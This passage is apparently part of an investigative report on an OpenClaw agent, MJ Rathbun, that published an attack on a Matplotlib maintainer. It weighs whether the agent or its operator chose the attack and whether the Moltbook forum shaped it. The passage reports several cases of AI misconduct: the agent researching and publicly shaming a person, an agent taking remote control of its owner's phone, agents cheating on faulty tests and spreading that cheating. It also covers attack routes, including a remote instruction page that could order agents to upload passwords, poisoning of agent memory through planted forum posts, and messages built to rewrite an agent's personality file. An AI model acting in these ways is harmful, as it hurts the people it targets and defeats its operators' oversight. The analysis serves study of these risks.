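Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reported that the site's homepage listed 32,912 agents and 22,046 comments on 30 January. He found plenty of "science fiction slop" about consciousness, but also practical advice, such as one agent's account of gaining remote control of its owner's Android phone. Some of the agents' stories were true. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent whose owner confirmed on Twitter that it had met another Indonesian user's agent on Moltbook and made an introduction.

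The agents rarely held conversations. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. It reports that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and that in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. An agent on Moltbook therefore mostly read other agents' posts and added its own, and seldom had to defend a position.

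### How an agent joined

Joining took a few minutes and needed a person at two points:

1. The operator copied a one-line message from the homepage and sent it to their agent. The message contained a link to Moltbook's instruction file and an order to follow it.
2. The agent read the file and ran the download commands in it. These saved four files to the agent's machine, including the Moltbook skill and a separate set of instructions for regular visits.
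3. The agent sent Moltbook a registration request. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, this was a single request that needed no prior login.
4. The agent sent its operator a claim link, and the operator posted on X to confirm that the agent was theirs. Moltbook also came to require an email check.
5. The agent added a Moltbook task to its heartbeat checklist, HEARTBEAT.md.

Rathbun is therefore unlikely to have come across the site by chance while looking for code to fix. The operator said they "connected" the agent, which fits the normal procedure, where a person starts the process and vouches for the agent at the end.

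### Instructions that could change every four hours

The task in HEARTBEAT.md was to check whether at least four hours had passed since the last visit to Moltbook and, if so, to fetch a page of instructions from the site, follow them, and note the time. The agent fetched the page again on each visit instead of relying on the copy it had downloaded when it joined, so whoever controlled the page could give new orders to every agent that still had the task.

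Willison warned that users had to hope the site's owner would never turn on them and the site would never be compromised. The page was dangerous in combination with OpenClaw's default settings, which let an agent run any command without a person's approval. A hostile version could have included a command to upload the operator's passwords. Some models would have refused, but the operator would not have seen the command in time to stop it.

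Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the page's influence in ordinary use by comparing 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with the agents' behavior before and after each change. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. Around 1 March, it rewrote the page and added an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48%, though other changes on the site may account for part of the drop.

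They also found that agents acted on numbered steps but mostly ignored general advice. Moltbook's skill file had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, yet 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Comment upvotes rose slightly, and only after Moltbook added upvoting to the checklist that agents carried out on each visit. This matters for the operator's claim. An ordinary forum post has even less authority than advice in the site's own files, so an agent that ignored the advice to upvote would not obviously rewrite its personality because of another agent's post.

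### What an account proved

A claimed account showed that someone had registered an agent and that a person with an X account had vouched for it, but not that a language model had written the posts. Moltbook gave each agent an API key, a credential much like a GitHub token, and anyone with the key could send the same requests by hand.

The person's identity was also uncertain. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, examined 18,651 X accounts that owned agents and found that 30.9% had no followers. People had probably opened some of these accounts just to get through the sign-up.

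For a few days, the account name on a post was even weaker evidence of who had written it. Li recounts that researchers at the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, including the keys for about 1.5 million agents. The data also showed that only about 17,000 people were behind those agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could use the exposed database to post as any agent.

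Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, cancelled all the keys and returned on 3 February. Li dates the start of the outage to 31 January in some places and 1 February in others, but only 1 February fits an outage of about 44 hours.

The number of registrations was also a poor guide to activity. Li found posts or comments from 55,932 agents up to 10 February, under 4% of the 1.5 million registered. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that most agents did not stay long. Of those that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had stopped at least two days before the 40-day study ended.

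The exposure probably has little to do with Rathbun. The agent probably started around 3 February, the day Moltbook came back with new keys. Even if Rathbun had joined earlier, a stolen Moltbook key would have let a stranger post there under its name, but not push to its GitHub website or edit files on the operator's machine.

### The Tsinghua estimate

Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". He mentions it as a reason to consider whether a person had posed as Rathbun, though he thought this unlikely. The figure almost certainly comes from Li, who measured something different.

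OpenClaw wakes agents on a timer, so Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent to post will do so at irregular times. For every author with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. The result, called the coefficient of variation, is zero if all the gaps are equal. Gaps of one, one, one and 13 hours have the same average as four gaps of four hours, but a coefficient above 1.

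| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Share of the 9,838 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The 54.8% is therefore a share of authors, not of posts, and it leaves out the 82% of agents that had posted fewer than five times. Agents in the autonomous group posted about twice as often as those in the human-influenced group, so the human-influenced group's share of posts was probably smaller than its share of authors. "Human-influenced" includes cases where an operator tells a real agent to post something, which is different from a person pretending to be an agent.

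Uneven timing is also weak evidence of human influence. If an agent wakes exactly on schedule but finds something worth posting on only one visit in ten, at random, the coefficient of variation for its posts will be about 0.95 without any human involvement, and a little more variation will push it over 1.

The outage could have had the same effect. An agent that posted every four hours for five days, with one 44-hour break when the site was down, would have a coefficient of over 1.3. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second to exclude duplicates, but not removing the outage. Some otherwise regular agents may therefore have counted as human-influenced.

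Zerhoudi and colleagues at Passau provide evidence that irregular timing and automation often go together. They examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their study and classed 99 as irregular. These agents posted and commented in rapid bursts, with a median gap of under four minutes. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. These results are not exactly comparable with Li's, because the Passau team counted comments as well as posts and set the threshold for irregularity at 0.7.

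Li's main check on the method was the outage. Moltbook had cancelled the keys, so people had to reconnect their agents, and Li expected those who prompted their agents by hand to notice first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. But Li contradicts this reasoning elsewhere in the paper, explaining a rise in regular posting from 3 to 6 February by saying that timer-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before the human operators.

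Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on. According to a note at the end, the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. The study still offers evidence that people were involved in some of the site's most famous content. The first posts about Crustafarianism, a joke religion based on crustaceans and moulting, came from an account with irregular timing, and Li found no viral theme that began with an account whose timing was clearly regular. But the 54.8% figure is of little use for estimating how likely it is that a person was posing as Rathbun, on a different website and for a different purpose.

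### Meta's purchase and the site's decline

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, about a month after the attack on Shambaugh, so it did not control the site when Rathbun was using it. The sale illustrates Willison's point about the instruction page, because an agent that still had the recurring task would have begun following instructions on a page Meta controlled, without its operator doing anything.

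Moltbook was still active on 11 and 12 February, when Rathbun attacked Shambaugh and then apologised to him, although Li wrote that the site had "largely wound down" by 6 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted up to 148,897 new posts a day on those dates. Comments fell below 10,000 a day at the same time, so agents were posting in bulk and few were responding. In early March there were still about 17,600 posts a day.

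The site seems to have declined after that. Maples log's *Weekly Moltbook* (2026), a blog written by an agent, reported on 30 April that the newest post in the feed was from late March. This is one agent's report, so it is not strong evidence, and the agent may not have seen everything because its owner had not yet completed the email and X checks for its account. But *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study published in August, also describes Moltbook in the past tense, as a network that had connected tens of thousands of agents "at its peak".

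### What connects Moltbook to Rathbun

The only evidence that Rathbun used Moltbook is the operator's statement. No Moltbook profile or post by the agent is publicly known. The statement could still be true. An agent that only read the forum would have left nothing for others to find, and an operator who wanted to stay anonymous had good reason not to reveal a claimed profile, because it would have led to an X account.

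Zerhoudi and colleagues have released their collection of posts, which covers the whole period when Rathbun was active. They replaced the agents' names with codes, so anyone looking for Rathbun's posts would have to search by subject, such as Matplotlib or computational chemistry. A match might show what Rathbun had posted, though not what it had read.

Nothing known so far suggests that anyone used Moltbook to plan, prompt or publish the attack. Every step in the agent's log of the attack took place on GitHub. If Moltbook contributed, it did so earlier and indirectly, by changing the files or the conversation that the model had in its context when it read Shambaugh's comment.

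The agent could have read a lot on Moltbook. If it joined on 3 February and visited every four hours, it would have checked the site about 48 times before the attack. If it switched to the half-hourly interval on 5 February, it would have checked about 300 times. However, the operator mentioned only some time on Moltbook "early on", so the agent may have stopped visiting well before it opened its pull request.

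### How forum text could have reached SOUL.md

The operator's explanation can be right only if the agent read posts that encouraged defiance or free speech, and those posts stayed in its conversation or notes long enough to influence it. The model must then have edited SOUL.md, which OpenClaw allowed it to do.

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the first part of this route. They built a private copy of Moltbook and connected agents running the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. Heartbeats ran in the main session, so whatever an agent read on the forum became part of the record it used for other work.

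The researchers planted posts containing false information, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security flaw. They then gave each agent a task to which the information was relevant. When the task came in the same session as the post, agents acted on the false claim in up to 61% of runs. They were much more likely to do so if all the comments under the post agreed with it. Without web search, an agent whose SOUL.md described its personality as bold followed the false claims in 61% of runs, compared with 17% for one described as skeptical.

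The false claims were less likely to carry over into a new session. The agent never wrote them into its long-term memory unless someone asked it to save something. A casual request to "jot down anything interesting from today" raised the rate to 27%, and an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings to the memory file raised it to 91%.

In the published messages, the operator never asks Rathbun to save notes. But the zero may be too low for Rathbun, because its SOUL.md included a standing instruction to update its files. OpenClaw also prompts agents to save notes from long conversations, which would have happened more often to an agent that worked around the clock. The bigger limitation is that the researchers tested only whether agents remembered false facts, not whether they changed their personality, and used a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

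Papadopoulos and colleagues come closer to that last step. They let agents modelled on OpenClaw, with its default SOUL.md, exchange messages in pairs. The researchers wiped the conversation after each meeting, so an idea could persist only if the agent had written it into a file. An automated process designed the messages to spread by repeatedly selecting and altering the ones that agents were most likely to adopt and pass on.

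Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its personality file, SOUL.md, with the text of a long message. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more reluctant to change the file and tended to keep the ideas in separate documents. So one agent can get another to rewrite its personality file, but success depends on the model, and nobody has said which models Rathbun was using on Moltbook.

Rathbun's file does not look like the product of such a message. The added lines read more like one person's idea of a good coding assistant. The successful messages typically contained orders to copy the text and pass it on, and many of them kept using words like resonance, echoes and mirrors. Rathbun's file has no such wording and no orders to recruit other agents. It also has no trace of Crustafarianism, whose website offered a script that would overwrite an agent's SOUL.md with the religion's five tenets.

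In these experiments, agents without a task were also easier to convert than agents with one, and Rathbun had a task from the start. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, but there is no sign that Rathbun was given one.

### Was there much defiance to absorb?

Moltbook's reputation for rebellious agents comes partly from a few widely shared posts. Using a keyword search, Li found anti-human content in 0.43% of posts before the outage and 0.06% after it, when Rathbun probably joined. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to compare comments with the posts they answered, and found disagreement in 0.01% of cases. If Rathbun learned to push back from other agents, it had few examples to learn from.

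Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a broader definition. They sorted about 2.5 million posts and comments by tone and classed 17.3% as manipulative, a category that includes anti-human rhetoric, flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Such content was especially common in posts about agents' identity and consciousness. An agent could have picked up from these posts the idea that humans treat AI unfairly, which appears in the attack on Shambaugh. But the idea could equally have come from the model's training data, which contains much fiction about mistreated robots.

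Research on how Moltbook affected its members also counts against the operator's claim. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part in the site only modestly changed the meaning of what agents wrote, and that agents did not become more alike by interacting directly. These findings are averages over many agents, so a few may have changed a lot. They also cover only what agents wrote on the forum, and an agent could in principle edit its SOUL.md without its posts changing much.

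### Evidence that agents copy one another

Agents can sometimes pick up bad conduct from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code aimed at the test and to report any impossible task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

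Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw one in the record also cheated.

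Vaid also tested larger groups without labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This setup is a little more like Moltbook, where nobody officially approves posts.

The setting is still very different from Rathbun's. Vaid's agents were working on the same problem as their teammates, and the record contained code that solved it. To copy its attack in this way, Rathbun would have had to see another agent publicly shame a maintainer over a rejected contribution, and no such post on Moltbook is known. Cheating on a test also takes less initiative than researching a person and writing 1,100 words about them.

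The effect also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The result most relevant to Rathbun is that the influence mostly faded when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. After a handover through notes, the rate was 39%. If Rathbun visited Moltbook only in its first days, anything it learned there would probably also have had to survive in written files, unless its main session was still running. In that case, some of what it had read, or a summary of it, could have remained in the conversation.

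### The operator's reasons for blaming Moltbook

The operator had something to gain from this explanation, because the attack looks like an accident if the line "Don't stand down" came from a forum full of other people's agents. If the operator typed the line, they told an agent with a public blog to resist being bullied, and the attack looks much more like a result they should have foreseen.

The operator presented the drift as an assumption and admitted that they could not tell when the lines had appeared. This counts in their favour, because a person inventing an excuse might have been more definite. They may simply have looked at the file after the attack, failed to recognise parts of it, and remembered that the agent had been on Moltbook.

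Even if they were right, Moltbook would not reduce their responsibility much. Someone had to send the agent the link and normally vouch for it on X. Through the resulting task, the agent regularly received instructions from a page the operator did not control.

The unpublished session records could be used to test the claim. A visit to Moltbook followed closely by a change to SOUL.md would support it, especially if the new line resembled a post the agent had just read. The agent could technically have picked up the lines from Moltbook, but on current evidence the operator is the more likely source, given the short time available, the wording of the lines and the studies of other agents.

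## Did the agent or its operator decide on the attack?

MJ Rathbun's published personality file contained no order to attack Scott Shambaugh. Whoever wrote the file, the decision to attack him came later, after he had closed the pull request. In the fourth part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers three accounts of who made that decision and gives odds for each:

| Account | Who chose to attack | Who produced the text | Shambaugh's odds |
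|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone | The agent | A language model | 75% |
| The operator directed or approved the post | The operator | A language model | 20% |
| A person posed as an agent | That person | The person, by hand or with a chatbot | 5% |

Shambaugh splits the first account into two versions, one in which the operator wrote the combative personality file and one in which the agent made it combative by editing it. He gives them one combined figure because nobody ordered the attack in either version.

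These odds are Shambaugh's own well-informed judgement, as he had no set of similar incidents from which to calculate them. He also had a stake in the answer, because he had publicly described the attack as the first of its kind, and an attack ordered by a person would be a more familiar form of harassment. But he lists the evidence against his preferred account and never treated it as certain. On 12 February, he thought it "more than likely" that no human had told the agent to do it, and in the second part he called a human prompt "entirely possible".

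The first two accounts are also hard to separate. The operator says that when the agent reported GitHub comments, they usually told it to respond without asking. If the agent reported the closure and got that answer, the operator would have told it to reply but would not have ordered or seen the attack. Under Shambaugh's definitions, this is minimal involvement and belongs to the first account, though some readers would call it direction.

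### The 59 hours of activity

Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack came about eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. He drew the timeline from GitHub's public record of the account's comments, pushes and pull requests. He used a spreadsheet from Robert Lehmann to learn how to collect the data, then gathered a fuller set.

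The run of activity is good evidence that a program was operating. It covers three nights, which is longer than one person could plausibly stay at a keyboard, and a team would have had little apparent reason to take turns impersonating a bot that offered small code fixes. The third account is therefore unlikely, at least if it means that a person did everything by hand.

But GitHub's data cannot rule out that someone sent the agent a message before the attack, because it covers only what the account did on GitHub, and the operator talked to the agent through OpenClaw. For example, the operator admits to telling the agent to act more professionally after the attack drew complaints, and that message does not appear in the data.

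Shambaugh also sorted the activity by time of day, which might have shown a person's waking hours. He concluded that the result mostly reflected the habits of US users, because the agent spent much of its time responding to other people. The hour of the attack doesn't show whether the operator was awake either. The attack came early on Wednesday, when the operator might have been asleep, but Shambaugh was awake to close the pull request shortly before, and the operator's time zone is not public.

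### The speed and style of the text

DeepakNess reports in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* that the agent linked to its attack about 30 minutes after Shambaugh closed the pull request. The attack was 1,100 words long, so a person would have had to type 37 words a minute without a break, leaving no time to look through Shambaugh's past contributions. A second post of about the same length followed. Shambaugh reasonably concludes that nobody did this by hand.

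The time between the closure and the post is equally consistent with the agent acting on its own and with its operator prompting it. An agent on OpenClaw's default half-hourly timer could have found the closure at its next heartbeat and written the post within minutes. An operator who saw the closure could have typed an order in a few seconds.

A model very probably wrote the attack, judging by the style of the posts. Shambaugh points to their dashes, bold type, headings, lists and short rhetorical questions, and to a tone that is equally grave throughout. The operator's statement, by contrast, has spelling mistakes and wanders from point to point. But style has the same limitation as evidence, because the text would look the same whether the model or an operator had chosen the subject.

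Speed and style do not fully rule out the third explanation, because Shambaugh includes in it a person who posted text written by a chatbot. That version is unlikely, because a blog, a record of code contributions and an account that openly belonged to an OpenClaw agent existed before the attack, and the activity continued for days afterwards. A hoaxer would have had to build all this without an audience and with little reason to expect the story to spread.

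Even so, an account does not show who is using it, as Gal Nagli of Wiz said of Moltbook (Fortune, 2026). Shambaugh also cites the Tsinghua estimate to support the third explanation, but the estimate is of little use here.

### What happened after the attack

Shambaugh counts the agent's apology as evidence that it acted alone, since a troll would be less likely to apologise and the agent attacked nobody else. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes the apology, in which the agent promised to keep its responses "focused on the work, not the people". The apology is modest evidence at best, because an operator might have ordered it, either to keep the story going after enjoying the first post or to end the trouble after being alarmed by the reaction.

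He also argues that an operator who was present would have taken the attack down after the apology. The operator's statement undermines this argument. By their own account they knew about the complaints, and they later published on the same website, but they left the attack online, either by choice or because they did not think to remove it.

The agent's comment that it had received guidance only after the Matplotlib incident is even weaker evidence. Shambaugh advised against giving it much weight in the third part but listed it as evidence for the first account in the fourth. His earlier caution was right, because the agent attributed the guidance to "MJ", its own name. Guidance to stop arguing would also normally come after an argument, so an agent that had been ordered to attack could truthfully have written the same comment.

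Shambaugh uses the operator's decision to come forward as evidence for both sides. Coming forward suggests they were not trying to hide their involvement, but waiting six days to do it suggests they did not regret what had happened. His own explanation is that once the story had spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. This is plausible, but it describes the operator's attitude after the attack, and they could have been equally fascinated whether they had ordered the attack or been surprised by it.

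The operator's statement included a conditional apology to Shambaugh, which The Decoder quotes: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh calls it half-hearted, which is fair, since he had already described the harm in public. But a careless operator could have written it as easily as a malicious one.

The operator's anonymity is similarly ambiguous. It let them avoid the consequences, but Shambaugh had offered to accept an anonymous reply, and public anger gave even an innocent operator a reason to hide. Mainly, it prevents anyone from questioning the operator or checking their past conduct.

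The attack may have had a financial motive. Someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN one to two hours after the story became popular on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The creator of such a coin can talk up its price and then sell, a scheme known as pump and dump. Shambaugh thinks the coin more likely came from opportunists with no connection to the agent. The timing supports him, because someone who had planned the attack to sell a coin would probably have had it ready before the story spread.

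### "I did tell it what to say"

The operator's denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, has three parts. The first is "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile", where GH stands for GitHub. The second is "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which, taken literally, is a confession. In the third, the operator says they did not review the post before it went up.

The operator probably left out "not" when they wrote "I did tell it". They had just written that they did not know why the agent had decided to post a "takedown", which would make no sense if they had dictated the post. The phrase "what to say or how to respond" also fits better after "I did not tell it", since most people would write "and" instead of "or" after "I did tell it". The statement contains many other slips, including "rather then" and "engagment". Shambaugh and The Decoder both treat the passage as a denial.

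Alternatively, the operator may have meant the sentence literally and been thinking of messages such as "respond how you want". In that case, their instruction on how to respond was to let the agent choose.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful events involving AI, has a copy of Shambaugh's post with the same wording, which rules out a later error on his page. But the database copied his text, so it can't independently confirm what the operator originally wrote. It is more accurate to quote the sentence as published and mention that "not" is likely missing than to add the word silently, which would make the denial look clearer than it is.

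Even with the word restored, the denial is fairly narrow. In the passages Shambaugh reprints, the operator does not say when they first learned of the closure, or whether the agent mentioned that it was planning a post. They also do not rule out having given a general instruction to hit back at anyone who got in the agent's way, a possibility Shambaugh had raised in the third part. The closest instruction in the published SOUL.md is to push back when necessary, but the operator could have given a stronger one in a chat message.

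One reason to believe the operator is that their admissions about supervision make them look bad, and a person inventing a defence would probably have claimed to be more careful. But the admissions also make the agent seem more independent, and Shambaugh notes that the excitement around OpenClaw could have given the operator a reason to exaggerate its autonomy. An enthusiast might prefer to be seen as the careless owner of a remarkable agent rather than as someone who used a bot to insult a volunteer.

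### The sceptical case

Willison noted early on that some Hacker News users doubted how autonomous the agent had been. He thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack on its own, but that it was also "trivial" to prompt one to do it while keeping full control. OpenClaw made either course easy, so we can't infer much about who had the idea from the fact that an agent published the attack.

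Gizmodo looked for signs on the agent's blog that someone had directed it, and found an earlier post titled "Today's Topic" that was a template with the blanks not filled in. One sentence read "Today I learned about [topic] and how it applies to [context]". Gizmodo inferred that the agent had instructions to turn every bug fix into a dramatic personal story, and that a careless individual was therefore responsible for the attack.

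The template is good evidence that someone had told the agent to blog, which the operator later confirmed, but not that anyone told it to attack Shambaugh. If anything, it suggests weak supervision, because someone checking posts before publication would be unlikely to let an empty form go online. Gizmodo's conclusion is also compatible with Shambaugh's first account, in which the operator may have been negligent without ordering the post. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Gizmodo objected to coverage that made the agent sound sentient or malevolent, and pointed out that AI companies such as Anthropic can benefit from stories about dangerous AI.

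Évelyne, one of Shambaugh's readers, thought a person was steering the agent as a character. She suggested that an operator who enjoyed playing a brilliant AI programmer might have taken the refusal personally, since Matplotlib had rejected the character for being an AI. The persona would then have made it easier to be cruel. She compared the case to Eurisko, an early AI program that became famous for finding a winning strategy in a game. By her account, the strategy came from an intense exchange between the program and its author. Her theory explains the anger well, but it requires an operator who was paying close attention. The unfinished template and the operator's description of their messages as short suggest that they were not.

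Another reader, Giovanni, noticed that a different agent had offered to fix a typo on Rathbun's website. Because models rarely misspell words, he took the typo as a hint that a person had helped write the site. He may be right, but the operator had asked for the site and had good reason to write some of its text, and a typo elsewhere on the site does not connect them to the attack.

In his second part, Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their websites, whereas this agent did not refuse. A commenter called ag objected that a person would not have asked for a "manipulative hit piece" but for an emotional response to discrimination, which a chatbot might well write. If so, an operator could have started the attack with a request that sounded harmless, and the lack of a refusal does not show who wanted the post.

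Another argument concerns precedent. People often write angry posts about rejected contributions, but in February nobody could point to another agent that had done so unprompted. Shambaugh himself lists this as evidence for the third account. The argument has since become somewhat weaker. Willison mentions that in December 2025, agents in AI Village, a project that lets models pursue open-ended goals, had sent prominent programmers unwanted "acts of kindness". Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 included a model that had contacted a police department about a homicide without anyone intending it to. Neither case is a personal attack, but in both, agents contacted real people in ways nobody had specifically requested, which is the part of Shambaugh's account that sceptics found hardest to accept.

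The evidence makes the third account very unlikely but does much less to separate the first two, because a prompted agent and an unprompted one would have left almost the same public record. The case for the first account depends mostly on the operator's word, the lack of an obvious motive for ordering the attack, and the agent's ability to carry it out alone. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the first account more likely than the second, but they do not justify a figure as precise as 75%.

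### Does it matter who decided?

Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose. In the fourth part, he argues that personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective", whoever decides on it. He adds that if the agent drifted into attacking him by accident, someone who wanted an attack could easily produce one on purpose.

He also describes himself as an unusually well-prepared target. He already used coding agents and knew how OpenClaw worked, so he recognised that the author was a program and did not fear that an obsessive stranger would come after him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he had several free hours that day to write a reply. Most people would have had none of these advantages, whether an operator or an agent had targeted them.

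"Cheap" is the best supported of his three claims, given the half hour between the closure and the link. "Hard to trace" is true for ordinary members of the public, though a court might have more success. "Effective" is less certain, because his estimate that a quarter of commenters sided with the agent is an impression, and he says his reply has worked for now.

The commenter ag objected that it matters a great deal who was responsible, because leaving this unclear lets people pass off deliberate abuse as a technical error. The objection is strong with regard to blame, and it also applies to prevention. An approval step or a better personality file could prevent an attack the operator doesn't want, but an operator who wants one would approve the post or write a worse file. The useful measures against a malicious operator are refusals by the model and some means of tracing the agent's owner.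 Shambaugh is right that attacks deserve attention whether or not the operator intended them, but the two kinds need different remedies.

On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) also predicted that both directed and unintentional harassment by agents would become more common. Matias linked to Shambaugh's first post and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

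### The Ars Technica retraction

Ars Technica published the article with the invented quotations on Friday 13 February, and Shambaugh spotted them when he read it. His website blocks AI programs from copying its pages, so he guessed that the authors had asked a chatbot for quotations, which made up plausible ones when it could not open his post.

TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site took the article down two days later and replaced it with an editor's note. It may have come down sooner, since one of Shambaugh's readers copied a message in which an Ars Technica staff member said on the Friday afternoon that they had already pulled it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the note, in which editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". According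 to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Ars Technica later dismissed the senior AI reporter who had apologised for the error.

The retraction concerned the quotations and does not cast doubt on the attack. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what was wrong with it, because some readers had already assumed the whole story was false.

The safest sources for quotations are Shambaugh's own blog and the agent's posts and GitHub comments, because a quotation that appears only in news coverage may come from the withdrawn article. The Decoder's report and the AI Incident Database's copy both repeat the operator's statement, so neither is independent evidence of what the operator did. The original documents also have weaknesses, since the agent invented details, the operator is anonymous and Shambaugh was the target. GitHub's activity data is the only major source that none of the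 three wrote, but it does not cover the operator's messages.

### Records that could settle the question

Little new information has emerged since February. By October 2026, Willison's post about the case had only one update, that the operator had contacted Shambaugh. The AI Incident Database's title for the incident still includes "Allegedly". As of early December, the operator had not publicly identified themselves, and no one had published the agent's session records or the names of its models.

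The most useful record would be the OpenClaw session transcript for the half hour before the attack. It would show whether a timer's standard instruction or a message from the operator started the run, and whether the agent announced its plan and got a reply. The history of SOUL.md would show whether someone later removed an instruction to retaliate. Shambaugh asked for that history before the operator came forward, so the operator had reason to know it was important.

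Both records were on the operator's machine and may no longer exist. In a farewell notice to the agent, quoted in part by The Decoder, the operator said they would permanently delete its virtual machine. They may have wanted to reassure people that the agent would not return, but if they deleted the machine without keeping a copy of the records, they also destroyed the best evidence for their own account. A copy released now would be less convincing than one released in February, because the operator has had months to edit it.

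Logs held by the model providers would be harder to dispute because the operator could not have altered them. The request that produced the attack should contain any order to write it. If the operator gave orders through a chat service such as Telegram or Discord, that service might also have the messages and their times. But these companies may have deleted their records by now, and investigators would first have to learn which companies' services the operator used.
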